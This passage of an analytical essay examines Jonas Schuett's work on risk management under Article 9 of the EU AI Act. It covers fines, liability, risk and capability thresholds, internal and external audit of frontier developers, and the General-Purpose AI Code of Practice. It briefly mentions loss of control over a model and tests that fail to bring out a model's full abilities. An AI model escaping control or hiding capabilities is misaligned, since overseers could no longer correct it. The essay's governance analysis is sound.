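The enacted rules on fines already offer a more modest solution. Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A careful process can therefore reduce the fine, but authorities can still review the decision. They could also adopt part of Göhsl's proposal by judging foreseeability based on what the provider could have known at the time, while still deciding for themselves whether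 the resulting risk was acceptable.

### Standards and outside checks

Outsiders will rarely check the decision before release. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers need an outside assessor unless they apply harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through those products' existing checks.

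A harmonised standard could have supplied the missing threshold. The European standards bodies are still drafting one on risk management, EN 18228. According to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft went to CEN's national members for comment in May 2026. The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. According to the German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

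So the standard will probably require the hiring company to set its limit by a reasoned method, but let the company decide whether that limit is 25 or 5. Following the standard does not yet give a provider a presumption of conformity, because the standards bodies must first adopt it and the Commission must publish its reference. Even then, a provider could use the standard to show that it had proper criteria, but an authority could still object that the criteria were too lax. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, though CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not yet harmonised.

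Fraser and Bello y Villarino would not have wanted technical committees to set the levels of acceptable risk. Industry insiders dominate these committees, which have little experience with human rights. But without set levels, the decision returns to individual companies, which have even less claim to make it on the public's behalf. The Commission can issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable risks for common uses would help more than another description of the process.

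### Fines

Schuett reported that a breach of Article 9 could cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Article 99 of the enacted text lowers this to €15 million or 3%. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum falls from €40 million to €30 million.

Small and medium-sized companies gain far more, because for them the lower of the two amounts now applies. A firm with a turnover of €10 million could have faced a fine of €20 million under the proposal and now faces at most €300,000. The Council had wanted to cap such fines at 2% of turnover, or €200,000 for this firm. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information remains a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

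Schuett expected fines to stay well below the maximum. He cited a study which found that most fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, ranged from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand euros. Nobody can test his prediction until the postponed rules apply. An order to withdraw a product may be a greater threat to many companies, because it would end all their sales of that product in the EU.

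### Liability to the people harmed

Fines go to the state. For compensation, Schuett wrote, the provider's customers could bring contract claims, and anyone the system harms could bring tort claims. He also wrote that a fined company might try to recover the money from the responsible manager, and that in some member states failing to have a risk management system might count as negligence in a criminal case. All of this depends largely on national law, and he left open whether Article 9 protects individuals in the way some tort claims require.

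In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have helped claimants. The new Product Liability Directive, however, makes Schuett's account out of date for physical injuries. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must apply it to products released after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. Once Article 9 applies, a patient injured by an AI-guided surgical robot could argue that poor risk management broke such a requirement.

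It still holds for the hiring tool, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or lost earnings alone. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected would have to sue the employer under equality law or the provider under national tort law. In Germany, a claim against the provider could still depend on whether Article 9 is meant to protect that applicant.

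## What the analysis means for frontier AI

Schuett wrote little directly about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems in existence. At the time, the Council wanted to extend Article 9 to general-purpose systems, while the amendments under discussion in Parliament ranged from doing the same to excluding such systems from the Act. Schuett left that question open, and only three of his points come close to the subject of frontier AI. He remarked that risk management would matter more as AI became more capable and general, he used a catastrophe as his example of a risk that a provider could hardly call unforeseeable, and he used a language model as his example of a model that produces toxic text.

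The legislators eventually wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models, so Article 9 does not apply to frontier models themselves. The paper is still relevant to frontier AI because Schuett developed several of its ideas in later work on frontier developers, and companies build high-risk products on frontier models.

### The three proposed amendments

Schuett ended the paper with three suggestions for Article 9 or the standards that would add detail to it. He wanted a passage on how a company organises risk management, including who is responsible for what. He wanted providers to check whether their risk management system works, most obviously through internal audit. And he wanted the law to make clear that the system should reduce risks to individuals, groups and society, not just to the provider.

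None of these appears in the enacted Article 9, but Article 17 covers part of the first. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes the risk management system and an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The 2021 proposal already contained this rule, so the gap was smaller than Schuett's suggestion implies. However, Article 17 does not require a company to separate the roles, so the same executive can be responsible for launching a product and for judging its risks.

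Article 9 follows the other two suggestions a little less closely. It now requires regular systematic review of the risk management process, but the people who run the process can also review it. The reference to health, safety and fundamental rights shows that the article is not about business risks, but the article does not mention groups or society. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include effects on "the society as a whole", but that term applies only to general-purpose models.

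### Three lines of defence

In December 2022, the month he posted the Article 9 preprint, Schuett also addressed who should be responsible for risk inside an AI company. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model common in banking. The first line is the managers who run research and product development and manage the risks of what they build. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who support and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board.

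Suppose a new model might help criminals break into computer networks. The research lead tests the model and adds safeguards. The risk team asks whether the tests were hard enough. Internal audit checks whether the risk team's objections ever change a decision, and tells the board if they don't.

There is little evidence that this arrangement reduces risk. Schuett cited a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it works. Critics say that the second line is often too close to the people it should challenge, or lacks the expertise to do so, and that spreading responsibility across several people can leave nobody in charge. Schuett took these criticisms seriously but thought that the model's success depended mostly on how a company implemented it. That may be true, but it makes the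 model hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation. The lack of expertise is especially worrying at frontier developers, where few people outside the research teams understand the newest AI models well enough to challenge the researchers.

Schuett found no public sign in 2022 that AI research labs or big technology companies had adopted the full three lines of defense model, although the technology companies did have internal audit. The second line still looked weak in July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic received 75% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received zero. For a management-level risk committee, Meta received 25% and the other four received zero.

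### Internal and external audit

Schuett developed his second suggestion in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). Non-executive board members work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit can tell it how reliable that assessment is.

Schuett's most convincing example concerns the commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in their published safety frameworks to pause development or deployment if their safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether the company had judged its safeguards honestly.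 They could also look for dangerous capabilities that the company had never tested for, and give employees somewhere to report misconduct.

Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. There is more evidence for internal audit than for the three lines model as a whole, but much of it concerns fraud and internal controls. One study he cited, with 37 participants from multinationals in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Managers' impressions of risk to the business are weak evidence about whether audit would prevent harm to the public.

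Internal audit also has limits that no company can fix by itself. It reports to the board, so it is of little use if the board wants to take a risk, and outsiders do not see its findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose audits by independent third parties with access to confidential information, such as model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Schuett, now named Jonas Freund, is one of the paper's 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim.

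Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which would require more access and less reliance on what the company says. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. So for now, even a good external audit leaves outsiders partly dependent on the company's honesty.

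### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Audits can show whether a company keeps to its risk limits, but Article 9 leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked how frontier developers should make that decision. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is instead based on what a model can do. If a model can attack critical software, for example, the developer must have extra safeguards in place before going ahead.

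An invented example shows how a developer could derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. The developer decides that its model may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing over €1 billion in damage by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it expects ten criminal groups to try using the model for such an attack. A model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own would raise each group's chance of success by 1 percentage point, or roughly 10 points in total. That is 100 times the limit, so the developer would need safeguards that stop about 99 of every 100 attempts. A weaker model that only speeds up routine programming would raise each group's chance by 0.005 points, or 0.05 in total, which is within the limit. The capability threshold lies somewhere between the two models.

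The result depends heavily on guesswork, because nobody knows how many groups would try. If 100 tried instead of ten, even the weaker model would exceed the limit five times over. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds could be used more directly once risk estimates become more reliable. The amount of training computation should serve only as a first filter for models that need a closer look, because it is an even rougher guide to risk than capabilities are.

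Setting a risk threshold first and deriving capability thresholds from it seems right for now. A capability threshold derived from a bad guess is still a bad threshold, but outsiders can at least test whether a model has reached it. Even with imprecise numbers, a company that fixes its risk limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that the risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could still deliberately underestimate the risk to stay below the limit. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

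Many experts share the worry about companies setting their own limits. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average, at 1.56, and the statement that companies alone should set them had the lowest, at −1.43. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), but those in the private sector were almost neutral (−0.08). The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so it cannot show support for using them.

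Companies have mostly adopted the part of the recommendation about capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 providers and found that none stated its risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity or documented how it had set that tolerance. Their capability thresholds may still be sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how much risk the companies meant to accept.

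Some companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief that Schuett co-wrote, found signs of this in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The argument is that if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company can relax its own without adding much to the total risk. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The brief describes the frameworks as of October 2025, and Anthropic has since revised its policy.

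The argument assumes that the company can accurately judge a competitor's model and safeguards, which is difficult from outside. It also assumes that a second dangerous model adds little risk beyond the first. That might be true when the danger is a terrorist who already knows about the first model and can easily switch to it, but it is not true of a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, because more users means more people harmed. Small concessions can also add up. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although each company could call its own contribution minor.

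### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that do not follow it must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

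The Code's process closely resembles the loop in Article 9, but the rules around that loop differ considerably.

| | Article 9 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The use of a system, such as recruitment | The capabilities of a model; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Risks covered | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce | Large-scale risks, including risks to society as a whole |
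| Acceptance criteria | None given | The provider's own, set in advance, usually as levels of capability |
| Duty to stop | Implied, and clear only for release | Explicit in the Code, for development, release and use |
| Outside review | Rare before release for listed uses | External evaluators, plus a report to the EU's AI Office |
| Enforcement | National authorities, from December 2027 for listed uses | The AI Office, since August 2026 for new models |

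The most striking difference concerns the duty to stop, which Schuett could only infer from Article 9, and only weakly for development. Signatories to the Code commit to proceed with development, release or use only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The duty is therefore clearer for frontier models than for the high-risk systems Schuett was writing about, but it is only a voluntary commitment, and Article 55 does not mention stopping.

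The Code's acceptance criteria combine risk thresholds and capability thresholds, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they generally define their risk tiers by what a model can do. They must also add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Signatories still choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. This is close to the arrangement the experts in the survey liked least. However, signatories must justify their criteria and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so at least one outsider can see the limits and object to them.

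The Code is less clear about comparisons with competitors. It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. Williams and colleagues found it uncertain whether companies may use similar comparisons to decide on safeguards against misuse or accidents.

All three of Schuett's suggested amendments have counterparts in these rules. The definition of systemic risk covers risks to society. Signatories must assess at least once a year after release whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, though they need not use an independent team. They also commit to defining responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation", according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The detailed measure separates oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance, which correspond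 almost one for one to the board and the three lines.

Schuett may have influenced the Code, but the evidence doesn't establish that he did. Markus Anderljung, his colleague and co-author on thresholds, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it, and GovAI reports that Schuett regularly advises frontier companies and governments. The drafters could equally have taken the three lines from banking and the capability thresholds from the companies' own frameworks.

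The rules for general-purpose models also took effect sooner, on 2 August 2025. Under the schedule in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. For large companies, the maximum fine is the same as for a breach of Article 9. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

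### When a frontier model meets Article 9

A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool has to follow both the rules for the model and the rules for the tool. More often, another company builds the tool on the developer's model. That company is then the provider under Article 9, and the developer has to give it information about the model. The provider may still be unable to retrain the model or inspect its training data, in which case it has to rely more on controls and on instructions to recruiters, even though safe design comes first under Article 9.

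Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. An employer that starts ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot could therefore take on all the duties of Article 9, probably without realising it. The intended purpose depends on what the original provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer can try to stay outside Article 9 by ruling out recruitment in those documents, but it is unclear whether that is enough if the developer knows that many customers ignore the exclusion.

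Applying Article 9 to the model itself would be harder, because much of the article depends on an intended purpose. A provider uses that purpose to decide which risks to look for, which test results are good enough, and what counts as misuse. If a model is meant for almost anything, hardly any use is outside its purpose. The Code avoids this problem by starting from capabilities and from a list of dangers that signatories must always consider, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

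Schuett's test of weighing risks against benefits also works poorly for frontier models. A hiring tool's benefits and harms come from the same use, so a provider can compare them. A frontier model may help millions of people write software and also help a few build a weapon. If the developer counts every benefit, it can justify almost any risk. A better test would be to compare the risk from the dangerous capability with what users would lose if the developer removed or restricted only that capability.

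Schuett's rule that providers must search harder for risks with a greater potential impact transfers much better. As he stressed in his work on internal audit, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Although a developer might argue that it could not have foreseen a particular one, it knows that such surprises happen and that the harm could be enormous, so the rule requires it to look for capabilities that nobody has predicted. The Code makes this concrete by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, alongside tests for the dangers already on the list.
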